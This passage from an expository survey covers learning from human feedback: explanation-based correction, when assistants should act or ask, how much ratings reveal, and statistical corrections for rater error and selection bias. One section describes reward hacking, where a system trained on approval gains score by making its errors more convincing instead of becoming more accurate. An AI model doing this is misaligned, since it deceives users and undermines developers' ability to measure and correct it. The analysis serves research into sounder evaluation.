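The group with explanations did better with the classifiers people used in the session, and gained about twice as much F1 per action. But those classifiers started with only ten words, and the labeling group had no way to choose better words. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, the labeling group did better because it had supplied almost four times as many labels. The labeling group was never ahead when the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions.

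Whether labels or explanations are the better feedback therefore depends on how long a label takes. A person can tell in a few seconds whether a message is about hockey, so 182 labels fit into half an hour. Checking whether a politician said something might take an hour per story, and then suggesting a few words could be a much better use of the time. The option to explain can also lead users to label less, and three people in the EluciDebug group labeled no messages at all.

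### Right for the wrong reason

A model can get the correct answer from an irrelevant clue. Suppose every fabricated story in the recommender's training data came from one website, whose pages all have the same footer. Let x₁ be 1 if a story contains an invented quotation and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if it has the footer and 0 otherwise. The recommender is trained to make w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equal 1 for fabricated stories and 0 for genuine ones. All the fabricated stories have both features and the genuine ones have neither, so any weights that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data.

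A model with weights (1, 0) relies on the quotation and one with weights (0, 1) relies on the footer, but they give the same output for every training story. If users rate only the predictions, both models receive the same thumbs-up and 10 out of 10. Correcting the label of every story would not distinguish them either. The difference appears only when a fabricated story arrives from another website and the second model classifies it as genuine.

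In Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the remedy is an algorithm called CAIPI, which adds explanations to active learning:

1. CAIPI selects an unlabeled example, using any of the usual active learning rules.
2. The model predicts a label.
3. A tool called LIME explains the prediction. It creates variants of the example with some parts missing, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.
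4. The user checks the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If it is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts. If both are right, the user has nothing to correct.
5. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the example with that part randomized or replaced, and gives them the same label as the original. These copies are the counterexamples.
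6. CAIPI adds the example and its counterexamples to the training set, retrains the model, and returns to step 1.

In the recommender, the user would see a correct prediction of "fabricated" with the footer highlighted, and mark the footer as irrelevant. CAIPI would then add a copy of the story without the footer, still labeled fabricated. This copy has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so w₁ must be 1. Since w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₂ must be 0, and the model stops using the footer.

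Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a patch in one corner whose shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections learned to use the patch and got 48 percent of the test pictures right. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82 percent. More counterexamples raised it to around 85 percent, about the same as penalizing the network for using the patch.

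In a second test, every colored grid satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so the labels could not show which rule was intended. Corrections steered one classifier toward whichever rule the researchers chose but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few pixels.

Simulated users made all these corrections and found every irrelevant part without error. Real users would probably miss some, and nobody would mark the patch in tens of thousands of pictures. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction because it relies on random variants, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often. Uncertainty sampling is another weakness because it rarely shows users the stories on which an irrelevant clue has made the model confident.

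People notice wrong reasons when they see them. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions with different explanations or none. When the explanations settled on the correct rule, 65 percent believed the system had learned it, compared with 12 percent when the explanations did not settle on it and 35 percent when there were none.

### Effort, mistakes and personal taste

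Detailed feedback takes thought. Students in the live email study said they had trouble finding words that fit one folder and no other. Still, Kulesza and colleagues found no difference in reported workload between people who explained and people who only labeled. The model's explanations are least useful at the start, when it has learned little and may highlight almost anything. Teso and Kersting recommend leaving them out for the first few rounds.

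Mistaken advice about a feature can do more damage than a mistaken label, which adds only one bad example. Raising the weight of "miracle" affects every story with that word, including accurate reports of a team's miracle comeback. In the live study, students chose the same folder as the email's original owner only 64 percent of the time, although Stumpf and colleagues note that the students might have done better with their own mail. Both email programs had an undo button, but it helps only if the user notices the damage. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when users may be unreliable.

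A system can also fit one user too closely. A close fit is mostly the purpose of a classifier for a personal inbox, and testing it against somebody else's folders may even penalize it for following its user's wishes. In a shared news recommender, however, one reader's dislike of a word would change the news for everyone. One solution is to store each user's corrections separately and change the shared model only when many users make the same correction.

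### Corrections to larger models

In naive Bayes, every word has a weight that the user can adjust. A large neural network has no single weight for a word such as "miracle", so users have to correct it through examples, penalties or written instructions. This makes it harder to tell whether a correction changed what the model relies on or only made its explanations look better.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) examined this problem by adding misleading clues to images, either in a small area, in the background or across the whole image. The effect of training on human explanations depended strongly on the method. The clearest gains came from using the regions people had marked as relevant to create additional training images, an approach similar to CAIPI's. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points and made the models rely more on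 the object. It worked when the misleading clue could be separated from the object, which is easier for a patch in a corner than for a tint over the whole picture.

Language models can explain an answer in words, but users then have to find the faulty step in a long passage of reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged the correctness of a model's reasoning more accurately with interactive explanations than with ordinary text, were better at finding where an error began, and took no longer. The experiment did not include retraining the model on the errors they found, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with faulty answers showed that the location of an error is useful feedback.

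*Editable XAI* proposes having a language model suggest edits and alternative rules that suit the user's goals, so that users don't have to think of every change themselves.

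## Mixed-initiative systems, where either side can start an exchange

An active learner asks questions to improve its model. A mixed-initiative system also asks what the user wants right now. Since it could act without asking, it has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Horvitz treats this decision as a comparison of expected utilities, the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. LookOut, his email add-on, uses a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wants to schedule an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

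### When to act, ask or do nothing

Suppose that drafting an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and −2 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.2 and settles the matter, because the system then acts only if the user says yes. The expected utilities are:

- Act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2
- Ask: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − 0.2 = p − 0.2
- Do nothing: 0

A system that can't ask should act when 3p − 2 is above 0, that is, when p is above 2/3. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2 and better than acting when p is below 0.9, so a system that can ask should do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.9, and act above 0.9.

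| p | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.70 | −0.10 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 | Act |

A question is most valuable here at p = 2/3, because an unwanted appointment does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good. Uncertainty sampling would instead ask when p is closest to 1/2. The range of p in which asking is best also depends on the penalty for asking. The range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75 when the penalty is 0.5. The system should never ask when the penalty is above 2/3.

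The utilities change with the situation. An unwanted appointment is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If the penalty for it is then 4 instead of 2, the system should keep asking until p reaches 0.95. A large screen lowers the threshold for acting because an unwanted window is less of a nuisance. The threshold is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse.

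LookOut also tries to make its mistakes less disruptive. It gives the user longer to read a long message before offering help. If it can't identify a day, it opens the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing the day. A question the user ignores disappears after a time that depends on p.

### What each kind of feedback can change

Different kinds of feedback affect different parts of this calculation:

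| Feedback | What it can change |
|---|---|
| The user accepts or cancels a drafted appointment | p for similar messages |
| The user opens the calendar after the system did nothing | p for similar messages |
| The user reads for ten seconds before opening the calendar | When to offer help |
| The user prefers one outcome to another | The utilities |
| The user gives the system a general trust rating | At most, how readily it acts |

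LookOut learns p from the user's behavior. If the user opens the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stores that message as a relevant example for later training. A simpler system might estimate p by counting how often the user accepts its actions. If a user has accepted 19 of 20 appointments drafted from lunch invitations, the system's estimate of p for such invitations is 0.95, and it acts without asking. If the user cancels the next three, the estimate falls to 19/23, or 0.83, and the system goes back to asking first.

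Developers can't tell from a trust rating of 3 out of 10 which messages the system misjudged, or whether it acted too often or too seldom. Suppose the system correctly estimates a 0.92 probability that the user wants an appointment drafted from a lunch invitation, but wrongly estimates 0.97 for newsletters that mention dates. They might respond to the low rating by doubling the penalty for unwanted action, which raises the threshold for acting from 0.9 to about 0.95. The system would now ask about lunch invitations, which it had handled well, and still draft appointments from newsletters. The developers would also be assuming that reported trust follows accuracy, which it may not.

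### Learning the utilities from choices

LookOut has default utilities, and users can change them or set the two thresholds directly. But people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, doubt that users can accurately tell a notification system how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption. Their alternative, a program called Arnauld, learns preferences from users' choices between concrete outcomes. They tested it with Supple, which designs screen layouts automatically by minimizing a cost function with more than 40 weights.

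Gajos explains in *Beyond Feature Relevance* that much earlier work had asked users for numerical ratings, and that people rate inconsistently unless the scale is well grounded. Arnauld instead shows two versions of a control, such as a slider and a drop-down menu for the brightness of a lamp, and asks which is better. The cost of a layout is Σ u_k f_k, where f_k measures how much of feature k is present and u_k is its weight. If the user prefers the slider, the menu should cost more:

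Σ u_k f_k(menu) − Σ u_k f_k(slider) ≥ m − ξ

Here m is the margin by which preferred options should win, and ξ is the amount by which this answer may fall short. Arnauld chooses the weights that maximize m minus a penalty on the sum of the ξ values. The penalty keeps the weights close to what the user said, but the program can still find a solution when answers contradict each other.

In simulations, Arnauld produced nearly ideal layouts after about 25 questions. With one of its two methods for choosing questions, it did so even when 10 percent of the answers were reversed. Gajos and Weld also had four experienced programmers try it, and all four reached weights they were satisfied with in 10 to 15 minutes. Two of them also set the weights by hand, which took 20 to 40 minutes. When these two then compared pairs of layouts, their choices contradicted their own hand-set weights 26 and 22 percent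 of the time. This is a sample of only two people, but the result fits the view that people judge outcomes more reliably than they choose numbers.

Users can also take the initiative through "example critiquing". They right-click a control they dislike and pick another, and Arnauld records the choice as a comparison. A local improvement can make the whole layout worse, for instance if a larger slider forces the controls onto separate tabs. When a change affects other parts of the layout, Arnauld asks the user whether the new layout is better overall. Gajos describes critiquing as a way for people to direct the learning once the program's questions no longer bring rapid improvement.

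### Assistants that ask clarifying questions

A request to a chatbot can have many possible meanings, and the chatbot can ask many different questions about it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the expected-utility rule to this case. The net value of a question q is

Σ_y P(y|q) V(b_y) − V(b) − c,

where V(b) is the expected utility of the best action given the assistant's current beliefs b, b_y is what it would believe after answer y, and c is the cost of asking. For the calendar at p = 0.7, this gives 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, the difference between asking and acting in the table above. The language model itself estimates the probabilities and predicts the user's answers. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a value above zero.

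Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one test at the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. The rule also depends on good probability estimates, and the models' estimates were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. If an assistant estimates p at 0.92 when it is really 0.7, it will act and gain 0.1 on average, when asking would have gained 0.5.

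Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, had less success with a version of this rule. They tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one point of the user's attention, plus up to one point for being hard to read and up to one for being unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators' judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75 percent of the time.

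| Method | Task reward (out of 100) | Attention cost (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| At most one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with each question checked against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 |

A simple limit more than halved the attention used and kept about nine-tenths of the reward. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per point of attention as any other model.

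An assistant that can look things up can also search instead of asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows mathematically that the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. In the paper, that number rises from zero when the penalty for asking is small to six when it is very large.

Other researchers train assistants to ask clarifying questions. Ordinary training rewards each response by itself, so a clarifying question looks unhelpful because it doesn't yet answer anything. Reward models trained on thumbs ratings can penalize clarifying questions for a similar reason. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a response for how the conversation goes afterward, using a second language model to simulate the user for the next few turns. The reward combines success at the task with an AI judge's score for engagement,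 minus a penalty for length.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way on a coding task and tested it on questions about short texts. The trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model and 15 percent for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 percent for the original model and 96 percent for GPT-4o. Much of the change was therefore a greater tendency to ask, whether or not clarification was needed.

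In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose better questions. They removed details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised the share recovered from 28 to 78 percent. When the model could not ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

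Training also improved the model's results with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants described a photograph to the trained or the untrained model and answered its questions for as long as they liked. The trained model's pictures matched the photographs more closely, although participants answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Its questions were about 21 words longer, which makes the question counts harder to compare. The study did not measure whether participants were more satisfied.

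### What happened to ratings when assistants asked more

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns and again at the end. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4 percent less time than with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while those of both models that asked questions rose. But people took longest with the model that was only instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

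Higher satisfaction does not mean users are catching more errors. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend one they could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

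| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The rise in satisfaction was partly deserved, since the recommendations followed the preferences people had given. But both groups received the same number of faulty recommendations, and the group that answered questions accepted more of them. These participants accepted 60 percent of errors on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent of other errors. They may have felt that the topic was settled, or the personalized answer may have looked more careful. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

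One group relied on the system more, checking less and accepting more, but three standard trust questions showed no significant difference between the groups. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked people directly whether the clarifying questions had made them trust the answer more, 81 percent agreed.

The experiment also suggests that acceptance can be misleading feedback. LookOut can treat an accepted appointment as evidence that the user wanted it, because the user can easily see what it has drafted. If an assistant asked questions and then learned in the same way from whether users accepted these recommendations, it would count half of the faulty ones as successes and be less likely to correct them.

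## How much a single rating can say about errors

Accepting a recommendation and clicking thumbs-up each give the system one of two possible signals. Information theory measures in bits how much such a signal can reveal. One bit is the information in a correct answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

A thumbs rating carries at most 1 bit about whether an answer was good. It reaches 1 bit only if good and bad answers are equally common and users never err. If the answers are equally common but users err with probability e, the rating carries 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e, the same measure of uncertainty that entropy sampling uses. When users err 20 percent of the time, H(e) is about 0.72, so the rating carries about 0.28 bits.

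A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries even less information when most answers are good. If 90 percent are good and users still err 20 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 0.10 bits. Out of 100 answers, users would give a thumbs-down to 8 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones, so an answer with a thumbs-down would be more likely to be good than bad.

Identifying the one fabricated story in a list of five takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if each story is equally likely to be fabricated. A score from 0 to 10 could carry that much information, since eleven equally likely scores would carry 3.46 bits. But a score that depends only on the list's overall quality is the same whichever story is fabricated, so it gives no information about which one it is.

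A rating also carries much less information than the number of steps on its scale allows. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how much it carries, using data in which people rated the same items twice. If a person's preference hasn't changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent, each rating reveals at least as much about the preference as it does about the other rating.

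| Steps on the scale | Most it could carry (bits) | Measured minimum (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.81 |

Increasing a rating scale from two steps to six roughly doubled the information in a rating, but increasing it from six to ten added nothing. Finer scales take longer to use, but Kluver and colleagues estimated that ten steps still gave more information per second than two (0.19 bits versus 0.11). This information is about people's tastes, and a rating can express a taste consistently without revealing any factual error.

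### Recovering single stories from list scores

One list score can't identify the fabricated story, but scores for many overlapping lists sometimes can. Suppose one of six stories is fabricated, and the recommender shows six lists of five, each leaving out a different story. If five lists score 6 and the list without story D scores 8, D is the fabricated one. Regression extends this to larger collections by estimating how much each story raises or lowers the scores of the lists that contain it. It works under four conditions:

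- Each story appears in several lists with different companions. If two stories always appear together, no number of ratings can separate their effects.
- There are at least as many different lists as unknown effects, unless the developers can assume that few stories are bad.
- Readers notice the bad stories, and each story affects list scores in a consistent way.
- The choice of list doesn't depend on how generously the reader scores. If a recommender shows political stories mostly to harsh raters, those stories will look worse than they are.

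Finding a bad story from list scores can take many ratings because the other stories dilute its effect. Suppose fabrication lowers a story's score by 5 points, and therefore lowers the average for a list of five by 1 point, and that scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 for unrelated reasons. The average of n scores then has a standard error of 2/√n. To keep false alarms rare among 1,000 stories, the developers might require the drop to be four standard errors. Each story would then need 64 scores for lists that contain it, or about 2.6 scores for the story by itself. Since each list score covers five stories, the total is 12,800 list scores or about 2,600 story scores. Under these assumptions, rating lists of k stories takes k times as many ratings as rating stories individually, even after regression has removed the effects of the other stories.

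Group testing, which was developed to find infected people with few medical tests, can do much better when bad items are rare and the answers are reliable. If 10 of 1,000 stories are fabricated, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of fabricated stories. Since m yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^m possibilities, finding the right set takes at least 78 answers to questions such as "Does this group contain a fabricated story?" For k bad items among n, the minimum is roughly k log₂(n/k), and *Improved bounds for noisy group testing with constant tests per item* (2020) describes a method based on repeated binary search that comes close to it. But in this example, the most informative first groups would contain about 70 stories, far more than a reader would check. With lists of five, showing every story once takes 200 lists.

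A score that reflects the number of bad stories can be more useful than a yes or no. Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* that exact counts can substantially reduce the number of tests. But when a fixed share of the items is bad, errors in the counts quickly eliminate this reduction. According to *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (2024), exact counts can identify every bad item among p items with on the order of p / log p tests, while noisy counts require at least on the order of p log p, which is more tests than items.

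Sharma, Harper and Karypis (2019), in *Learning from Sets of Items in Recommender Systems*, tried to infer users' ratings of single items from their ratings of sets. On the film site MovieLens, 854 users gave single scores to 29,516 sets of five films that they had already rated one by one. Most set scores were within half a star of the user's average rating for the five films. Some users consistently scored sets below that average, as if judging them by their worst films, and others scored above it. Both tendencies were stronger when the films in a set had very different ratings.

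The researchers then trained models on the set scores alone and predicted the users' ratings of other films. The best model had a typical error of 0.971 stars. Predicting each user's average set score for every film gave an error of 0.976 stars, so the models learned almost nothing about individual films from the set scores. Each film appeared in only about 12 sets on average, and the models had to learn each user's taste rather than one effect shared by all users. Fabrication might be easier to detect if all readers reacted to it the same way. It would also help if readers judged a list by its worst story, because the other four stories would not dilute their reaction.

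A recommender can also learn from features that many stories share, such as their website, so it doesn't need to show each story repeatedly. But even if readers reported the exact share of fabricated stories in every list, learning from n lists of k stories would never be easier than learning from nk individually labeled stories, as *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) points out. For some problems, the number of lists needed falls at best in proportion to log k, so making lists much longer helps little.

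### How users' mistakes distort approval

Averages over many ratings are better suited to measuring the whole system, but approval is not the same as accuracy. Let p be the share of answers that are good, s the chance that a user approves a good answer, and t the chance that a user disapproves of a bad one. The approval rate is

a = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p).

The first term counts good answers that users approve, and the second counts bad answers they approve by mistake. Suppose s is 0.95 and t is 0.40, so users recognize most good answers but miss most errors.

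| | Accuracy (p) | Errors users catch (t) | Approval (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 40% | 91.5% |
| More accurate system | 95% | 40% | 93.25% |
| Less accurate, more convincing system | 88% | 30% | 92.0% |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of bad answers but raises approval by only 1.75 points, because each point of accuracy changes approval by s + t − 1, or 0.35 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, developers would need about 3,600 ratings for each version, compared with about 430 if the labels were always right.

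The less accurate system is a more serious problem. Its accuracy fell by 2 points, but its approval rose because its errors became harder to spot, and more ratings would only make developers more certain of that rise. At 90 percent accuracy, lowering t from 0.40 to 0.30 raises approval by one point, as much as an accuracy gain of almost 3 points. A system trained to maximize approval could therefore raise its score by making its mistakes more convincing, which is a form of reward hacking.

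### Correcting for the mistakes

If the developers know s and t, they can solve the equation for accuracy:

p = (a + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

For the original system, this gives (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction requires s + t to be greater than 1. If the sum is 1, users approve good and bad answers equally often, so approval contains no information about accuracy.

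The correction depends on accurate values of s and t. If developers used the old t of 0.40 for the more convincing system, they would estimate its accuracy at 91.4 percent instead of 88 percent and again conclude that it had improved.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with AI judges instead of users. A judge model marked two models' answers to biology questions, and it was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of the models. The model that was actually 4.8 points more accurate scored 12.7 points lower in the raw marks. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Developers therefore need to measure s and t again for each new version.

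To estimate s and t, experts can check a sample of answers that users have also rated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of ratings, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that the experts checked. Suppose the experts check 200 random answers from the original system and 20 are bad. Even with unlimited user ratings, the corrected estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the developers ignored the ratings and used the share of those 200 answers that the experts called good, the margin would be about 4 points. The corrected estimate has the larger margin because the correction divides every uncertainty by 0.35.

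A method called PPI++ avoids this problem by starting from the experts' result and adjusting it with the ratings, giving them less weight when they are less informative. In this example, it would narrow the margin from about 4.2 points to 3.9, so thumbs from users who miss 60 percent of errors add little to a modest number of expert checks.

The correction can also fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalog were below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers an automated judge that catches about a fifth of the faults in AI agents' conversations. If the judge reported faults in 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 percent. If it reported none, the correction could set no limit on the true rate.

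### Why ratings alone do not reveal the error rates

The approval rate gives developers one equation with three unknowns. With s fixed at 0.95, an approval rate of 91.5 percent fits all of these systems:

| Accuracy | Errors users catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 75% |

A million more ratings would make the 91.5 percent figure more precise but wouldn't rule out any row. To do that, developers have to add information or make an assumption. One option is to have at least three people rate each answer. With three raters, the shares of answers with zero, one, two and three approvals give three independent numbers, enough to solve for p, s and t. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) explains that such methods rely on the labels being independent. But a convincing fabrication is likely to fool all three people, and their agreement would then look like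 evidence that the answer was good. Chatbot users also seldom rate the same answer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of reliable labels instead. They let the error rates differ between responses, because users agree more about a missed instruction than about whether sympathy is better than practical advice. The method trains a reward model in four steps:

1. A small network estimates two error rates for each response x. One is μ(x), the chance that a user rejects it if it is good (1 − s), and the other is ν(x), the chance that a user approves it if it is bad (1 − t).
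2. CleanRM converts each rating r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, into (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to one rating. With μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.60, an approval becomes 1.14 and a disapproval becomes −1.71. Neither is a possible quality, but at 91.5 percent approval they average 0.90, the true accuracy.
3. It compares the converted ratings with the clean labels, matching responses that are similar in content, and adjusts the network to reduce the differences. The matching uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.
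4. It trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the model's error when the true label is good and ℓ₀ its error when the true label is bad, the loss for an approval is [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν), and for a disapproval it is [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

With the same error rates, the loss for an approval is 1.14ℓ₁ − 0.14ℓ₀, and for a disapproval it is 2.71ℓ₀ − 1.71ℓ₁. Disapprovals get larger weights to make up for the many bad answers that users approve. If the estimated error rates are right, the loss is on average the same as it would be with perfect labels.

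Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, keeping 5 percent of the training labels clean and adding errors to the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each reward model accounted for. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
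| Best earlier method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the benefit came from estimating separate error rates for each response. With one error rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer was only 0.10. The better reward models also improved the language models trained with them. A Qwen model scored 0.79 on one safety test after training with CleanRM, compared with 0.67 without correction.

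These errors were simulated, with probabilities based on another reward model's predictions. Real users' mistakes may be harder to predict from the text, especially when an error in the answer convinces users who don't know the subject. Clean labels also have to come from someone who can spot such errors, and labeling 5 percent of 100,000 ratings means checking 5,000 answers.

### When most users do not rate

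The calculations so far assume that the users who rate answers are typical of all users. Suppose instead that users rate 0.5 percent of good answers and 2 percent of bad ones, and that every rating is correct. Out of 10,000 answers from a system that is 90 percent accurate, 9,000 are good and receive 45 thumbs-up, while 1,000 are bad and receive 20 thumbs-down. The approval rate is 45 out of 65, or 69 percent.

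The odds of approval are the odds of a good answer multiplied by the ratio of the response rate for good answers to the rate for bad ones. Here the odds are 9 × 0.5/2 = 2.25 to 1. If a redesigned button lowered the response rate for bad answers to 1 percent, approval would rise to 82 percent with no change in the answers. A redesign that doubled both rates would leave approval the same.

Users' mistakes and missing ratings can also combine. Suppose users judge answers with the earlier error rates and are four times as likely to rate an answer they disapprove of as one they approve of. Approval is then 73 percent, below the true accuracy of 90 percent, even though users overlook most errors. A low approval rate therefore doesn't show that users are catching the system's mistakes.

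*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that developers can't infer the response rates from the ratings either. Developers know the number of ratings and the share that are positive, but there are three unknowns: the system's quality, the response rate of satisfied users and that of dissatisfied users. The 45 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down could equally come from a 69 percent accurate system whose users rate 0.65 percent of answers.

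In their simulation, about 62 percent of the answers were good according to GPT-4's scores, but only 26 percent of the ratings were positive. Adjusting for how often users asked about each topic raised the estimate to 36 percent. This was still too low because, within each topic, dissatisfied users were more likely to respond. They then added rough assumptions about response rates, such as that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. This gave an estimate of 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 72. When they simulated users whose satisfaction did not affect whether they responded, the same assumptions made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the raw average.

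Treating silence as a rating doesn't remove the bias, because users may like an answer without responding to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example that people often copy useful facts but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. If users copy 30 percent of answers, they may have liked only those, or they may have liked 60 percent and copied half of the ones they liked. Developers can avoid the bias by having experts check a random sample of all answers, rated or not.

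## An experiment on rating a whole set of recommendations

List scores can help a recommender find fabricated stories only if such stories lower the scores of the lists they appear in. Heuer and Breiter tested this in May 2017 with 82 students, 73 of them male, from six IT classes at a German vocational school. The students had no formal training in machine learning, so the researchers first explained how such systems learn and why some mistakes are inevitable. They also gave examples of fake news, such as a report that Pope Francis had backed Donald Trump.

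In the first phase, each student rated 20 Facebook posts one at a time. Eight came from quality media, four from tabloids and eight from fake news blogs. Students saw the headline, opening paragraph, picture and source, along with the numbers of likes, comments and shares, but could not open the article. They scored each story from 0 ("you can't be too careful") to 10 (the story can be trusted).

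In the second phase, students gave a single score, on the same scale, to each set of five stories they had not seen. The researchers presented each set as the recommendation of a machine-learning system. The program picked the stories by the median rating other students had given them in the first phase. It counted a median of 0 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high, and showed the five stories in random order. The recommendations were not personalized, although students believed they were.

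### Ratings of single stories and of sets

Students could mostly tell good sources from bad ones when they rated single stories. The six highest-rated sources were all quality media, with medians from 4.5 to 6, and a fake news blog came last with a median of 1. The exception among the quality media was a public television broadcaster, which ranked eighth, but its median of 4 came from 25 ratings of one post. As a check, nine media researchers ranked the 13 sources by trustworthiness. With one exception, they also placed the quality media above the tabloids and fake news blogs. Neither group consistently placed the fake news blogs below the tabloids.

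These results agree with *Trust in news on social media* (Heuer and Breiter, 2018), in which 108 German high-school students rated single stories and their ratings matched experts' rankings of the sources.

Ratings of sets were harder to interpret. The table compares the median scores with three simple rules that students might have followed, assuming that a typical low story deserves a 2, a medium one a 5 and a high one an 8.

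| Set of five stories | Median score | Average of the stories | Middle story | Worst story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medium | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
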